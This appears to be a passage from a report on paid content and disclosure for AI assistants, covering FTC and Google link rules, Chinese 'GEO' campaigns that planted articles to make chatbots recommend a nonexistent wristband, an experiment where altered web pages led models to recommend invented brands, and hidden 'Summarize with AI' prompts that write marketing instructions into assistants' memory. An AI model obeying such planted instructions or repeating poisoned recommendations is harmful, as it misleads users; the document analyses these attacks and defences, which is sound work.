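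People who received the advice discounted it after the disclosure, but too little to offset the extra exaggeration, so their estimates were worse than those of people who had heard no disclosure. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, and that they feel freer to mislead someone they have warned.

Real advisers, however, can face consequences. In another laboratory experiment, *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (Church and Kuang, 2009) found that disclosure combined with the threat of sanctions reduced biased advice. Advertising law already provides some sanctions. A label does not permit false claims about the product, and under the Guides a paid endorser must still give an honest opinion. A chair reviewer who lied more boldly because the review was labeled would commit a second violation.

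The coin experiment also depended on an adviser who knew about the disclosure and could adjust the advice to allow for it. If an operator attaches a notice to a review after publication, the reviewer cannot exaggerate in response, though sellers could adapt once they expected such notices. Open labelling may even have a commercial benefit, since Amazeen and Wojdynski found that readers were most receptive to native advertising when the publisher was more transparent about its commercial nature.

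## Paid links and paid rankings in search engines

Companies were buying better search rankings two decades before AI assistants began passing paid text on to human readers. Some paid search engines directly for a higher position, and American regulators responded by asking search engines to label paid results for their users. Others paid websites for links and articles that would lead a search engine's software to rank the companies higher. Google responded by requiring publishers to mark paid links in a page's code so that its ranking system can ignore them.

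### Labels for people who search

In July 2001 the campaign group Commercial Alert complained to the FTC that seven companies, including Microsoft, AOL Time Warner and AltaVista, were putting ads in their search results without disclosing them. The FTC (2002) replied in a staff letter that distinguished paid placement, where a website pays for a higher position in the results, from paid inclusion, where it pays to be added to the search engine's index or to be added sooner.

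The staff reasoned that search engines had traditionally ranked results by relevance, so people could reasonably expect relevance to determine every result's position. They compared undisclosed paid placement to the infomercials and imitation magazine articles that the FTC had already acted against. They also cited a survey in which 60 per cent of American internet users had not heard that some search engines took fees for prominent listings. Once they knew, 80 per cent said it was important for the engines to disclose the fees, although 56 per cent said a clear notice would not affect whether they used the engine.

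The seven companies ran 12 search sites, and 11 of them already kept paid placements apart from the other results. The main problem was the labels. The staff thought "Sponsored Links" was a step towards clear disclosure, but that "Spotlight" and "Resources" did not indicate payment. They were more flexible about paid inclusion, because a programme that adds sites without changing their order can give users more choice. In their view, an engine should prominently disclose any paid inclusion that distorts its ranking, and an engine that lists only paying sites should make clear that it is an advertising medium. They thought none of the companies that used paid inclusion explained it adequately.

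The staff's letter also covered metasearch engines, which send a query to several other search engines and display the results. The staff encouraged companies that supply results to other websites to discuss with those websites whether users could still tell which results were paid. An AI assistant that fetches results from another company's index is in much the same position as a metasearch engine. The staff evidently wanted disclosures to stay with results passed from one company to another, but they did not settle who would be liable if a disclosure was lost.

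They recommended no formal action, but said this did not mean they had found the practices legal. A journalist who had covered search since 1996 later told the agency, in Search Engine Land's *A Letter To The FTC Regarding Search Engine Disclosure Compliance*, that it seemed to be failing to enforce its guidelines.

In June 2013 the FTC's staff wrote again, to seven general search engines, including Google, Bing and Yahoo!, and to 17 that specialised in shopping, travel or local business. By then, paid results had become harder to recognise. The staff warned that failing to distinguish them from unpaid results "could be a deceptive practice" and recommended visual cues and clearer labels. They also mentioned voice assistants on phones, and wanted paid results to stay distinguishable whatever form search took in future.

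In the cover letter to the specialised engines, the FTC's staff also asked them to make clear if results were "based at least in part on payment by a third party". The staff were writing about the engines' own business models, and therefore about payments that the engines arranged or at least knew about. The chair maker's payment to the review site was different, although the quoted words, read literally, would cover an assistant's answer that relies on the paid review. The letters are therefore good authority for labelling places that the operator sells in an answer, but much weaker support for a duty to label text that somebody else paid for.

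Search engines now label their ads, but many people still don't recognise them. For *An Empirical Investigation on Search Engine Ad Disclosure*, Lewandowski, Kerkmann and colleagues (2017) surveyed and tested a representative sample of 1,000 German internet users. Forty-two per cent said they did not know that companies could pay Google for preferred listings, or did not know how to tell ads from other results. When asked to mark the ads and the unpaid results in screenshots, only 1.3 per cent got everything right, though a person who missed one ad may have recognised most of them. A Google engineer has disputed a separate report that more than half of people aged 18 to 34 could not tell ads from unpaid results (Search Engine Journal, *Google Refutes Claims That Users Can’t Recognize Paid Search Results*).

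### Why a paid link distorts ranking

Links between websites help search engines judge which pages deserve attention, because a link usually means that somebody found the other page worth recommending. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, turned this idea into a formula called PageRank in the late 1990s. In one common form, the score of a page p is

PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d · Σ PR(q)/L(q)

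Here N is the number of pages on the web, the sum runs over every page q that links to p, L(q) is the number of links on page q, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. Each page's score is divided among the pages it links to, so links from high-scoring pages are worth more.

Suppose the web had a million pages and none linked to the chair maker's page. That page's score would be 0.15 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.00000015. If the maker then bought a link from a news page with a score of 0.001 and 50 outgoing links, the link would add 0.85 × 0.001 ÷ 50, or 0.000017, which is more than 100 times the original score. Google now combines links with many other signals, so this calculation can't predict a real ranking, but it shows why sellers want links from well-known sites.

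The link has this effect even if nobody clicks on it. A notice reading "Advertisement" above the article would protect the article's readers, but the link would still add to the chair maker's score. People who searched for office chairs and never opened the article would get results that the payment had changed. Protecting them requires a second notice, written for the ranking software.

### The "nofollow" and "sponsored" attributes

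Google first created such a notice to deal with spam in blog comments, where people posted links to sites such as discount pharmacies to raise those sites' rankings. Google's *Preventing comment spam* (2005) announced that links with the attribute "nofollow" in their code would earn no credit when Google ranked websites, though the attribute would not count against the linked site. Yahoo! and MSN Search supported the plan, and the makers of WordPress, LiveJournal and other blogging software agreed to add the attribute automatically to links that visitors posted.

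Google soon recommended the same attribute for paid links. In September 2019, Google (2019) added a more specific one, "sponsored", for links that come from advertisements, sponsorships or other compensation agreements, and another, "ugc", for links in user-generated content such as forum posts. If the paid review links to the chair maker's shop, the site should write the link like this:

`<a rel="sponsored" href="https://chairs.example.com/model-5">Model 5 office chair</a>`

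A reader sees only an ordinary link with the words "Model 5 office chair". The notice is in the page's source code, which few shoppers open.

Google used to ignore every "nofollow" link, but since 2019 it has treated all three attributes as hints to weigh along with other signals. It explained that the words in a link help describe the page it leads to, and that looking at all links helps it detect unnatural patterns. It still expected to leave marked links out of its ranking in most cases.

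Publishers have good reason to mark a link as sponsored when they are in doubt. They risk a penalty if they leave a paid link unmarked, but if they mark an unpaid one, the worst outcome is that the linked page gets no credit for it. That is a small loss for the linked site and none for the publisher. Under other disclosure rules, people who disclose too much are commonly worse off for it.

The codes are less useful for finding out who paid for what. Google accepts either "nofollow" or "sponsored" on a paid link, and publishers also use "nofollow" for links they don't want to vouch for. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google*, Google's John Mueller said all the attributes have the same basic meaning, that Google need not take the links into account. A ranking system needs little more information than that, but an assistant could not infer from "nofollow" that the chair maker had paid,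 so it could not tell the buyer. Even "sponsored" would not show who paid, or whether they bought the link, the article or the top place in its ranking.

### How Google finds and punishes unmarked links

Google's spam policies treat buying or selling links for ranking purposes as link spam. This includes exchanging money for a post that contains a link, sending someone a free product in return for writing about it and including a link, and paying for native advertising whose links pass on ranking credit. Google accepts that paid links are a normal part of the web's economy, and allows them if they are marked `rel="nofollow"` or `rel="sponsored"`. A contract that requires a link but does not let the publisher mark it also breaks the rules.

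Google uses automated systems to find breaches, and members of the public can report breaches too. Its staff also review some sites by hand and can impose a "manual action", which lowers a site's pages in the results or removes them. Google tells the site's owner about a manual action through Search Console, its service for people who run websites, and the owner can ask for reconsideration. But Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining site reputation abuse* that owners get no notice when Google's automated spam system, SpamBrain, demotes a page.

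Google can act faster than the FTC because it does not have to prove deception in court. But it can take away only the traffic from its own search engine. Losing that traffic matters greatly to an established magazine, but much less to a firm that can abandon one review site and open another.

Nobody seems to have good figures on how many paid links carry the required code. Google's policy and instructions for publishers give none, and an outsider would struggle to estimate the share because an unmarked paid link looks the same as an unpaid one. So the codes show that publishers can disclose payments to a machine with little effort, but not that most of them do.

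Google's rule also has a different aim from the FTC's, so a publisher can satisfy one and break the other. The chair review complies with Google's link policy if its link carries the "sponsored" code, but it still deceives its readers if it has no visible notice. A publisher who prints "Paid for by the manufacturer" in large type but leaves the link unmarked has told readers about the payment but broken Google's rule.

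### A code for the whole article

A link attribute describes only one link, but the chair maker paid for a whole article. Schema.org, a shared vocabulary that websites use to describe their pages to software, has a more fitting type, *AdvertiserContentArticle*, for an article that an outside party has "paid to place or to produce to its specifications", including advertorials, sponsored content and native advertising. If a publisher included this type in the code that describes the page, software could recognise the article as paid even if it contained no links.

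The definition has no properties of its own, so it does not require the publisher to name the payer or describe the deal. Schema.org lists it as "pending", which according to *Markup for News* means a term still awaits wider review and feedback from people who have used it.

Publishers also have little incentive to adopt the schema.org type for paid articles. Google's *Article (Article, NewsArticle, BlogPosting) structured data* says that marking up an article can lead to better titles, images and dates in search results, but the type for paid articles is not among the three named in its title. Publishers mark paid links because Google may penalize them if they don't, but its spam policies include no penalty for omitting the schema.org type.

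### Paid pages on trusted sites

A seller can also benefit from a site's reputation by placing its own page on that site. Google says its systems generally treat a new page as being as good as the rest of the site, so a casino advertising page on a respected medical site starts with an advantage that comes from the site's other content. Marketers call this practice "parasite SEO" (search engine optimization). Rijo cites one practitioner's estimate that a placement costs from $600 to more than $2,000, depending on the host site's authority.

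Google announced a policy against the practice in March 2024 and began enforcing it that May. Rijo reports that within a day, coupon sections of CNN, USA Today, Fortune and the Los Angeles Times had stopped ranking, while Forbes and the Wall Street Journal had blocked theirs from Google beforehand. In September 2024 Forbes Advisor began to lose visibility, and one analyst counted 1.7 million search queries for which its pages had dropped or disappeared. Google has never confirmed a manual action in that case, which shows that it can be hard for outsiders to tell whether Google has enforced a rule.

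The policy does not forbid paid articles as such. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) explained that native advertising intended for a publication's regular readers would not usually confuse them and "doesn't have to be blocked from Google Search". The policy targets pages that a publisher hosts mainly because its site already ranks well. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) warned that moving such a page to another part of the same domain does not solve the problem and could lead to broader action against the site.

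When Google's reviewers examine such a section, they consider its design, its quality, who takes responsibility for it and whether the same text appears elsewhere. They also consider whether it visibly discloses its commercial purpose, so here being open with readers gives a publisher some protection from the ranking system's rules. In one of Google's examples, a business publication hosts an article about CBD oils that names no author, carries no notice of its commercial purpose and copies an online marketplace. Google would probably act against this article, but not against a coupon section that clearly discloses its commercial character, names the publisher as responsible and is properly integrated into the site.

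Publishers objected that Google was punishing ordinary commercial partnerships. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that requires Google to give publishers fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access to its search engine (SCL, *European Commission launches investigation into potential Digital Markets Act breach by Google*, 2025). The Commission was concerned that Google's anti-spam policy affected a "common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise their websites" (JURIST, *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy*, 2025). Google's chief scientist for search, Pandu Nayak, called the deals "a pay-to-play scheme designed to fool our ranking systems and users".

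By May 2026 Google had offered to change the policy, according to a Commission document described in Reuters' *Google offers changes to spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine* (2026). Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) announced the new arrangement on 28 August. Since 30 August, manual actions under the policy have not affected the results that people see in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google may instead treat the paid section as separate from the rest of the site. Over time, casino pages, for example, would then compete with other casino pages without the help of the medical site's reputation. Google still demotes such pages elsewhere.

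Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* quotes a Commission spokesman who welcomed "the repeal of this policy" and said the Commission would monitor its replacement. Google still reviews the sections and can separate them, so "repeal" overstates the change. In July 2026, the Commission imposed €890 million in fines on Google over its treatment of its own services in search and its restrictions on app developers, not over this policy.

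The dispute was about demotion, not the duty to mark paid links, which Google still applies in Europe. If a dominant operator made its assistant disregard every paid article, publishers could complain, as they did about Google, that it was cutting off a legitimate source of income. Their complaint would be weaker if the assistant used the article and told the buyer who had paid for it.

### Whether AI assistants use these codes

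Google applies the same spam rules to its AI answers as to its ordinary results. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* reports that Google clarified this on 15 May 2026 without adding new rules. The policies' definition of spam now includes attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search.

Even so, the link codes do little to keep the paid chair review out of an AI answer. The "sponsored" code stops the link from raising the chair maker's page in search rankings, but it does not lower the review's own ranking. The review can still rank well, reach the model and supply the answer's praise for the chair. The spam policies also do not require Google's AI answers to tell users about the code. A publisher could therefore follow every Google rule on paid links without the buyer learning of the payment.

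Other operators do not appear to have disclosed whether their assistants read these codes. An assistant that relies on a search engine's index may benefit from them indirectly, because the engine has already discounted the marked links in its rankings. To use them directly, the assistant's software would have to keep the codes, which retrieval often discards, and pass them to the model or act on them. There is no basis for assuming that ChatGPT or any other assistant does this.

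GEO also gives sellers less reason to buy links. According to Wen and colleagues, GEO firms measure their success by how often assistants mention or cite a brand, and where in the answer it appears. The chair maker could therefore pay for a review that names its chair but contains no links. Google could still treat the review as an attempt to manipulate its AI answers, but the site would have no link to mark as paid.

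## Paid articles planted for chatbots: China in 2026

Articles of this kind, which promote a product by name and need no links, became a national scandal in China in March 2026. Every 15 March, the state broadcaster, China Central Television (CCTV), airs an evening programme about companies that mistreat consumers. The 2026 programme showed how a marketing tool got chatbots to recommend a wristband that did not exist.

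### The Apollo-9 wristband

For the programme, a GEO industry insider invented a health-tracking wristband called the Apollo-9. Its supposed features included "quantum entanglement sensing" and a battery life on the scale of a black hole, according to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media. The insider used the Liqing GEO Optimization System, a program sold openly on a Chinese shopping site, to produce and spread reviews by imaginary customers and experts.

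Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, reported that within hours of more than a dozen articles going online, two mainstream AI models were recommending the wristband to people who asked about smart wearable devices. Other accounts describe a slower spread. The China Media Project says that one popular chatbot recommended it within hours and several platforms did so after three days, while Caixin Global, a business news outlet, says that two models ranked it highly within days. In all three accounts, a small batch of articles influenced chatbot recommendations in less than a week.

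ByteDance said that such systems did not affect its chatbot Doubao, and Alibaba said that they did not affect the core reasoning capability of its Qwen model. Alibaba's reply may be true, but it does not address the problem, because a model can reason correctly from false pages and still recommend a wristband that does not exist.

The Apollo-9 articles, as reported, were ordinary promotional text that anyone could have read. The China Media Project describes the trade as using hidden instructions, which are a different technique.

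### What the services cost and promise

GEO services are cheap by the standards of advertising. The China Media Project cites prices of 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765) for three months. *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks* (Lv) reports that one firm charged 3,600 yuan per quarter for a single keyword and promised to get the client into several models' recommendation lists within seven working days. The cheapest packages cost 9.9 yuan, less than $2, according to *从9.9投毒到千元承诺包，AI的榜一大哥谁都能当？* (古, 2026), an article on the business site Huxiu.

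One firm told CCTV it had served more than 200 clients in a year and could put a product in the top three on almost any AI platform. CGTN, CCTV's English-language channel, reported that some firms also plant false information about a client's rivals. The founder of one GEO company said clients all hoped others would not "engage in AI poisoning, even as they themselves do it". That fits the adverse selection Wen and colleagues predicted.

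The firms' guarantees are doubtful. Answers vary with the model, the wording and the account, so the firms are selling a probability that the brand will appear, as 古 points out. The usual proof of delivery is also weak. *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), an investigation by the Beijing newspaper 北京青年报, found that firms ask a chatbot questions before and after the campaign and count the job as done if the brand now appears. This test is easy to pass if the firm chooses the questions.

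Estimates of the market's size are no more reliable. The research firm iiMedia, cited by Lv, expects the global GEO industry to reach $266.3 billion by 2030. Global Info Research, cited by Caixin Global, expects $7.3 billion by 2031, less than a thirtieth as much.

Many clients are small or new brands that cannot afford large campaigns and would otherwise rarely appear in chatbots' answers. But Caixin Global also describes listed companies that pay about 50,000 yuan a quarter to shape chatbots' answers to investors before an earnings announcement. The GEO firms first record how chatbots answer likely questions, then spread articles that support the company's preferred account. They promise that 80 to 90 per cent of investors who ask chatbots about the earnings will get that account.

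### How planted articles influence an answer

A planted article works only if a chatbot retrieves it and changes its recommendation as a result. Wen and colleagues called text that gets retrieved a "retrieval booster" and text that changes the recommendation a "ranking shifter". Chinese firms achieve both effects with ordinary prose.

A chatbot can retrieve an article only if it appears on a site that the chatbot's search covers. An employee of a GEO firm told 北京青年报 that the firm pays for space on news sites, including trade and local ones, because models give established media more weight. The firm also posts through "self-media" accounts, which individuals and companies run on large portals, because these cost less and accept material that news sites would reject.

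The articles try to change the recommendation by supplying rankings, scores and expert opinions, which a model would use to compare products. They also repeat one another, and a model may treat a claim that appears on many pages as a consensus. Lian Yunbo, who works on AI at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, compared this to giving the model a reference room that someone has already doctored. In one case, an obscure liquor brand used small websites to claim that it had outscored Moutai and Wuliangye, two of China's most famous brands, and several AI platforms then listed it among the top ten.

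A "Sponsored" label does not show who paid for a review. If the chair maker pays for 12 reviews on 12 sites and every site prints that label, a model could still count them as 12 separate sources in the chair's favour. To prevent that, each label would have to name the payer.

Much planted text probably has no effect. Wang Sheng, an executive at the state news site People's Daily Online, told the newspaper that operators clean, sort and weight the pages they collect, so a poor promotional article may be just noise. The sources a chatbot displays are also not necessarily the ones its answer was based on.

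### The polluted-page experiment

CCTV's demonstration showed that planted articles can work, but not how often. Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, tested this with 12 language models, six closed and six with open weights. They chose 225 real products in 15 categories, wrote a shopping question for each, and saved ten pages from a live web search.

On the top three pages, they replaced the most prominent real brand with an invented one, such as "Lange phone". They kept the web address, the order of the results and the surrounding text. Each model then answered the question using the ten pages, and Luo and Chen counted it as fooled if the invented brand appeared in its answer:

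fooled rate = fooled answers / (models × products) = 1,154 / (12 × 225) ≈ 42.7%

Individual models recommended invented brands at rates from 13.3 to 73.8 per cent. The invented brand came first in 57 per cent of those answers. When Luo and Chen gave models the original pages in 275 trials, no invented brand appeared, so the altered pages were responsible. Larger models were not safer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended invented brands about three times as often as the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. A shorter English version of the test gave broadly similar results.

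The type of product made a large difference. On average, the models recommended the invented brand for 81.7 per cent of restaurant questions, but only 22.8 per cent of questions about phones and computers. Luo and Chen suspected that models resist false pages when they already know a market well. To check, they asked the six open-weight models for brands without giving them any pages, and measured how far each pair of models agreed:

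J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A and B are the sets of brands that two models name. If each names five chair brands and three are the same, they name seven different brands in total, so J is 3/7, or about 0.43. Categories where the models agreed more had lower fooled rates (correlation −0.65). Fifteen categories is a small sample, but the result suggests that planted text works best where buyers also have the least information.

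The experiment's title needs qualifying because a single altered page can fool a model but usually doesn't, even when it ranks first. Luo and Chen tested single altered pages only on the open-weight models and only for digital products. A page at the top of the results fooled the two most vulnerable models in 27 per cent of cases. In any lower position, the rate was between 1 and 4 per cent.

Ranking first may be easier than it sounds, because for just over half of the questions, the top result was a user-generated page, such as a forum or blog post, on a site where anyone with an account can publish.

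Some answers also added praise that was not on any of the altered pages. When asked about screen protectors, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro recommended an invented brand and described it as popular in technical communities. If an assistant added similar praise when using the paid chair review, naming the review's sponsor to the buyer would not correct that praise, because it came from the model.

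Luo and Chen tried four defences:

- *A sceptical instruction.* They told the models to be cautious about unfamiliar brands and to look for agreement between sources. The fooled rate rose by 10.5 percentage points overall, and by 44 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Luo and Chen think the instruction made models dwell on a name they would otherwise have passed over. The request for agreement may also have helped a brand that appeared on three pages.
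- *A filter based on prior knowledge.* It removed any brand that the model would not have suggested without the pages. This caught 95 per cent of the invented brands, but also discarded 62 to 79 per cent of the legitimate recommendations.
- *A filter based on agreement.* It kept only brands that appeared on at least four of the ten pages. It caught 90 per cent of the invented brands and discarded 52 to 73 per cent of the legitimate recommendations. Since Luo and Chen had altered only three pages, a seller who planted four could do better.
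- *Reordering the pages by type of publisher.* Editorial pages came first, then commercial ones, then user-generated content. On the open-weight models, this lowered the fooled rate from 50.4 to 42.1 per cent without discarding any legitimate recommendation.

Reordering is the only one of the four that an operator could use without seriously harming its recommendations, but it still left most of the invented brands in place. It would probably do even less against firms that buy space on news sites, because it moves pages from those sites to the top.

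Having models reason longer did not help either. When Luo and Chen switched off the reasoning step in two smaller models, the rates at which they were fooled fell by 18 and 9 percentage points.

These figures don't measure how often real campaigns succeed. In Qiu and Mei's formula, they correspond to the chance that a model picks a product once it has a given set of pages. Luo and Chen put the false text into the top results themselves, but a seller has to get it there first. They also used models and web pages from the first half of 2026, and newer models may behave differently.

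It also matters that the brands were invented, because the filter based on prior knowledge would let through a paid review of a famous chair and block an honest review of a new one. Luo and Chen did not test whether a label on the altered pages would have changed the answers.

### What Chinese law requires

China had no rules specifically about GEO when CCTV showed the programme, as Cheng noted, but Article 14 of its Advertising Law already required ads to be recognisable to consumers as ads and forbade the media to disguise them as news reports. Ads in the mass media must also carry the word "advertisement". GALA's *Regulating AI Marketing in China*, an overview from a network of advertising lawyers, cites the labelling duty and the law's ban on false or misleading claims among the existing rules that cover GEO.

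The market regulator, 国家市场监督管理总局, sets more detailed rules in its *互联网广告管理办法* (Measures for the Administration of Internet Advertising, 2023). They cover text and any other form of online promotion that sells a product "directly or indirectly". Anyone who publishes ads online for an advertiser has a publisher's duties, and that would include a GEO firm that posts articles for the chair maker. Article 9 repeats the duty to make ads recognisable. It also requires the word "advertisement" on product reviews and personal recommendations that come with a shopping link.

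The Chinese rules are in one respect easier than American law to apply to text written for machine readers. The FTC has to show that an unlabelled review is likely to mislead reasonable consumers. Chinese law also requires that consumers be able to recognise an ad, but it separately requires the ad to carry a particular word. A site that published the paid chair review without that word would break this second requirement even if its only visitors were crawlers. However, the requirement applies to the page, and the rules do not make clear what a chatbot that reads the page must tell its user. Zhao Binghao, a law professor quoted by Caixin Global, argues that advertising and competition law was written for traditional media and leaves liability for AI-generated answers unsettled.

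Two sets of rules from 2026 add to these duties. In June, the cyberspace and market regulators issued joint standards for online product evaluations. According to Gasgoo's *National Cyberspace Administration, State Administration for Market Regulation Jointly Issue* (2026), a report from a car industry news site, reviewers must prominently disclose commissions, sponsorships and conflicts of interest with the manufacturer. They must test products that ordinary customers can buy and may not select only the convenient figures from a test report. The standards do not apply to individual customers' feedback. They fit the paid chair review better than any other Chinese rule because they require the site to disclose the payment even if the article has no shopping link.

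The market regulator also issued two documents on internet advertising in April and presented them at a press conference on 16 June (戴, 2026, *聚焦弹窗、AI广告乱象 市场监管总局出台互联网广告新规*). The first is a general notice, dated 15 April according to Digital Policy Alert's *State Administration for Market Regulation issued notice on deepening governance* (2026). The second began a six-month campaign on 20 April (Digital Policy Alert, 2026, *State Administration for Market Regulation issued notice on key tasks*). It requires platforms to intercept illegal ads and label AI-generated ones. It also targets "matrix-style" advertising, in which a company promotes something through a network of rented self-media accounts. GEO firms that spread articles across many such accounts use much the same method.

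A label for AI-generated advertising does not necessarily disclose who paid. The same is true of the labels in 国家互联网信息办公室's *关于印发《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》的通知* (2025), the cyberspace regulator's rules on AI-generated content, which provide for both visible labels and hidden ones that software can read in a file's data. Under such rules, a paid review by a human writer does not need a label, even though an honest article drafted by a chatbot may. Still, the rules show that Chinese regulators are willing to require machine-readable labels, and a hidden label could in principle also name a sponsor.

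The cyberspace regulator has separately started a campaign against abuses of AI, with "AI data poisoning" among its main targets. 北京青年报 defines poisoning as injecting harmful, false or misleading information to change a model's output. That definition covers the Apollo-9 articles but does not obviously cover an accurate review whose only fault is a missing label.

Voluntary standards are less developed. GALA reports that CAICT and more than 20 institutions discussed basic requirements for authentic, traceable and transparent content, and describes proposals to start rating the credibility of GEO services in the first quarter of 2026. Such ratings could cover both false claims and hidden payments, depending on what the assessors check.

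| Measure | Does it target false claims? | Does it target undisclosed payment? |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising Law and 2023 internet advertising rules | Yes | Yes, through the duty to make ads recognisable |
| 2026 standards for online evaluations | Yes, including skewed tests | Yes |
| Market regulator's task list, April 2026 | Yes, as part of illegal advertising | Partly; its AI label concerns how an ad was made |
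| 2025 rules on labelling AI-generated content | No | No |
| Cyberspace regulator's campaign | Yes | Not explicitly |
| Proposed ratings of GEO services | Yes | Possibly, through transparency requirements |

### Two fines for false claims

Two local regulators have fined GEO firms since the programme, both under competition law. In June, the market regulator in Beijing's Chaoyang district fined Baifu Technology 50,000 yuan, about $7,250. According to 每日经济新闻's *6块荣誉牌匾是假的，“市场占有率49%”也是假的，百付科技被罚5万元并道歉* (2026), inspectors found six award plaques on Baifu's office wall, with titles such as "most influential brand in China's GEO industry". The company had bought them for 2,400 yuan in total.

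Baifu had also used GEO to promote itself. It claimed a score of 99.6, a 49 per cent market share and a 99 per cent renewal rate, all adapted from competitors' marketing. It had a media broker place these claims on several sites to improve its position in AI answers. Its contracts with clients promised a place in the top three or top five. It drafted the clients' articles with chatbots and sent them to the broker without checking whether they were true. Baifu apologised, but said the case concerned only its own publicity and had harmed no client.

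Shenzhen's market regulator imposed the second fine, also of 50,000 yuan. *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026), an October report by the technology site IT之家, describes a small firm that used software to study which content chatbots tend to select, then made up industry ratings and posted them on several social platforms. The regulator treated this as false publicity under Article 9 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law and the rules on unfair competition online.

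These fines are large for Chinese advertising cases. Digital Policy Alert's *General Administration of Market Supervision published enforcement actions against illegal online advertising* (2025) reports 22,185 cases and 111 million yuan in fines for the first three quarters of 2025, an average of about 5,000 yuan per case. But a listed company reportedly pays 50,000 yuan for a single quarter of GEO, so a firm with 200 clients could treat a fine of that size as a minor business expense. 北京青年报 found that the trade continued after the March programme and had changed mainly in its vocabulary. Firms that used to offer to make models recommend a product now offer "source management".

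Neither regulator based its fine on a missing advertising label. Fu Zhong, a former prosecutor, told the newspaper that the only test of whether content is "poison" is whether it contains untrue information. That test fits both fines but does not cover unrecognisable advertising, which Zhang Dezhi of the China Advertising Association named in the same article as a separate breach of the Advertising Law, alongside false publicity.

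### Which text a label would remedy

Labelling every Apollo-9 article as an advertisement would have done little good. A careful assistant might have given the articles less weight, but they would still have described a wristband that did not exist. People who invent experts are also unlikely to label their work honestly. Dealing with false text requires penalties, removal and checks on whether the product and its reviewers are real.

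Other paid text would pass such checks. In an interview reported by 陈, 杨 and 王 in *《环球时报》记者调查采访GEO服务公司*, law professor Yao Jia described an AI summary that listed five cleansing oils, four from major brands and one from a brand that hardly anyone knew. Yao said the fifth looked like an advertisement, but that such items are not always labeled. The oil may be real and perfectly good. If the brand paid for the articles behind the summary, the shopper lacks only that fact, and a label could supply it as long as the assistant passed the label on.

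The paid chair review belongs in the same category as the cleansing oil. Every statement in it may be true, in which case fact-checking would find nothing wrong and the grounds for the two fines would not apply. The industry's own idea of good conduct might not exclude it either. Yue Qi, chief product officer of Meijing Technology, told 北京青年报 that the industry is exploring "white-hat" GEO, which avoids false information, spam and technical loopholes, and makes good content more visible by compliant means. Compliance should include following advertising law, but the description does not mention payment.

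Many planted articles are misleading and also lack any disclosure of who paid for them. For example, the listed companies that Caixin Global describes could use accurate figures but leave out the bad ones and hide that they paid for the article. With a label, investors would know that the company was the source, but they still wouldn't have the missing figures.

Some proposed remedies could make undisclosed payment more profitable. News organisations and academics have asked regulators for a "white list" of sources for models to prioritise, with mainstream media at the top. This would keep out many fabricated reviews from self-media accounts, but it would also benefit the news organisations proposing it. The China Media Project warns that the official alarm about poisoned AI serves the Communist Party's wider control of information. GEO firms already pay for space on news sites because models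 give those sites more weight. If a white list increased that weight and nobody enforced the labelling rules, a paid article on a listed site would be worth more to advertisers than it is now.

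## Hidden instructions and pages served only to agents

Anyone could read the articles that Chinese firms planted for chatbots. Other commercial text reaches an assistant without its user seeing it, because the seller hid an instruction behind a button or because a website shows agents a different page than it shows people.

### "Summarize with AI" buttons

Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the reader's own assistant and asks it to summarise the page. In February 2026, Microsoft security researchers reported that some companies had hidden a second request in these buttons, to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. If this worked, the assistant saved the request in its memory, the notes it keeps about a user between conversations, and might favour the company weeks later, when the reader had forgotten the click.

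The researchers found the buttons by reviewing AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days. They counted more than 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts put whole passages of marketing copy into the assistant's memory. The researchers traced the practice to free, ready-made tools whose makers advertised them as a way to get cited in AI answers.

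These figures count attempts, whether or not they succeeded. Microsoft did not say how many links it had reviewed, so the figures can't show what share of such buttons are manipulative. It said the prompts' effects varied between assistants and over time.

Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, filters out known patterns of manipulation, separates users' instructions from outside content, and lets users view and delete what it has stored. In several cases, the researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. They also published searches that companies' security staff can use to find such links in email and workplace chats. But users are unlikely to delete a memory they don't know about, and separating instructions from content is harder with these links than on an ordinary web page, because the request reaches the assistant as if the user had typed it.

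### Why an instruction differs from an endorsement

An endorsement is evidence that a model can weigh. How much it should count depends on how much likelier the reviewer is to praise a good product than a bad one:

odds after the review = odds before it × P(praise | good) / P(praise | bad)

Suppose the office chair is as likely to be good as bad. If an independent reviewer praises 60 per cent of good chairs and 20 per cent of bad ones, a favourable review raises the chance that it is good from 50 to 75 per cent. If a paid reviewer praises 95 per cent of good chairs and 90 per cent of bad ones, the chance rises only to about 51 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show why it is useful for a model to have a label identifying which kind of reviewer wrote the review.

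An instruction to recommend the chair adds no evidence to this calculation and is meant to make the model recommend the chair without weighing the evidence. In Qiu and Mei's formula, a paid review is one of the retrieved documents, D, and better evidence in the other documents can outweigh it. An instruction stored in memory changes u, the user's preferences, because the assistant treats it as something the user wanted. It can therefore affect the recommendation whatever the assistant retrieves.

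### Label or prohibition

Labeling a hidden instruction would not protect the buyer if the model followed the instruction anyway, and a seller would have no reason to write an instruction that the label caused the model to ignore.

The button could be acceptable if the reader consented. If its text explained that clicking would also ask the assistant to trust the website, a reader who clicked would be making that request knowingly. Requiring consent is stricter than requiring a label, because the reader has to agree before anything enters the assistant's memory.

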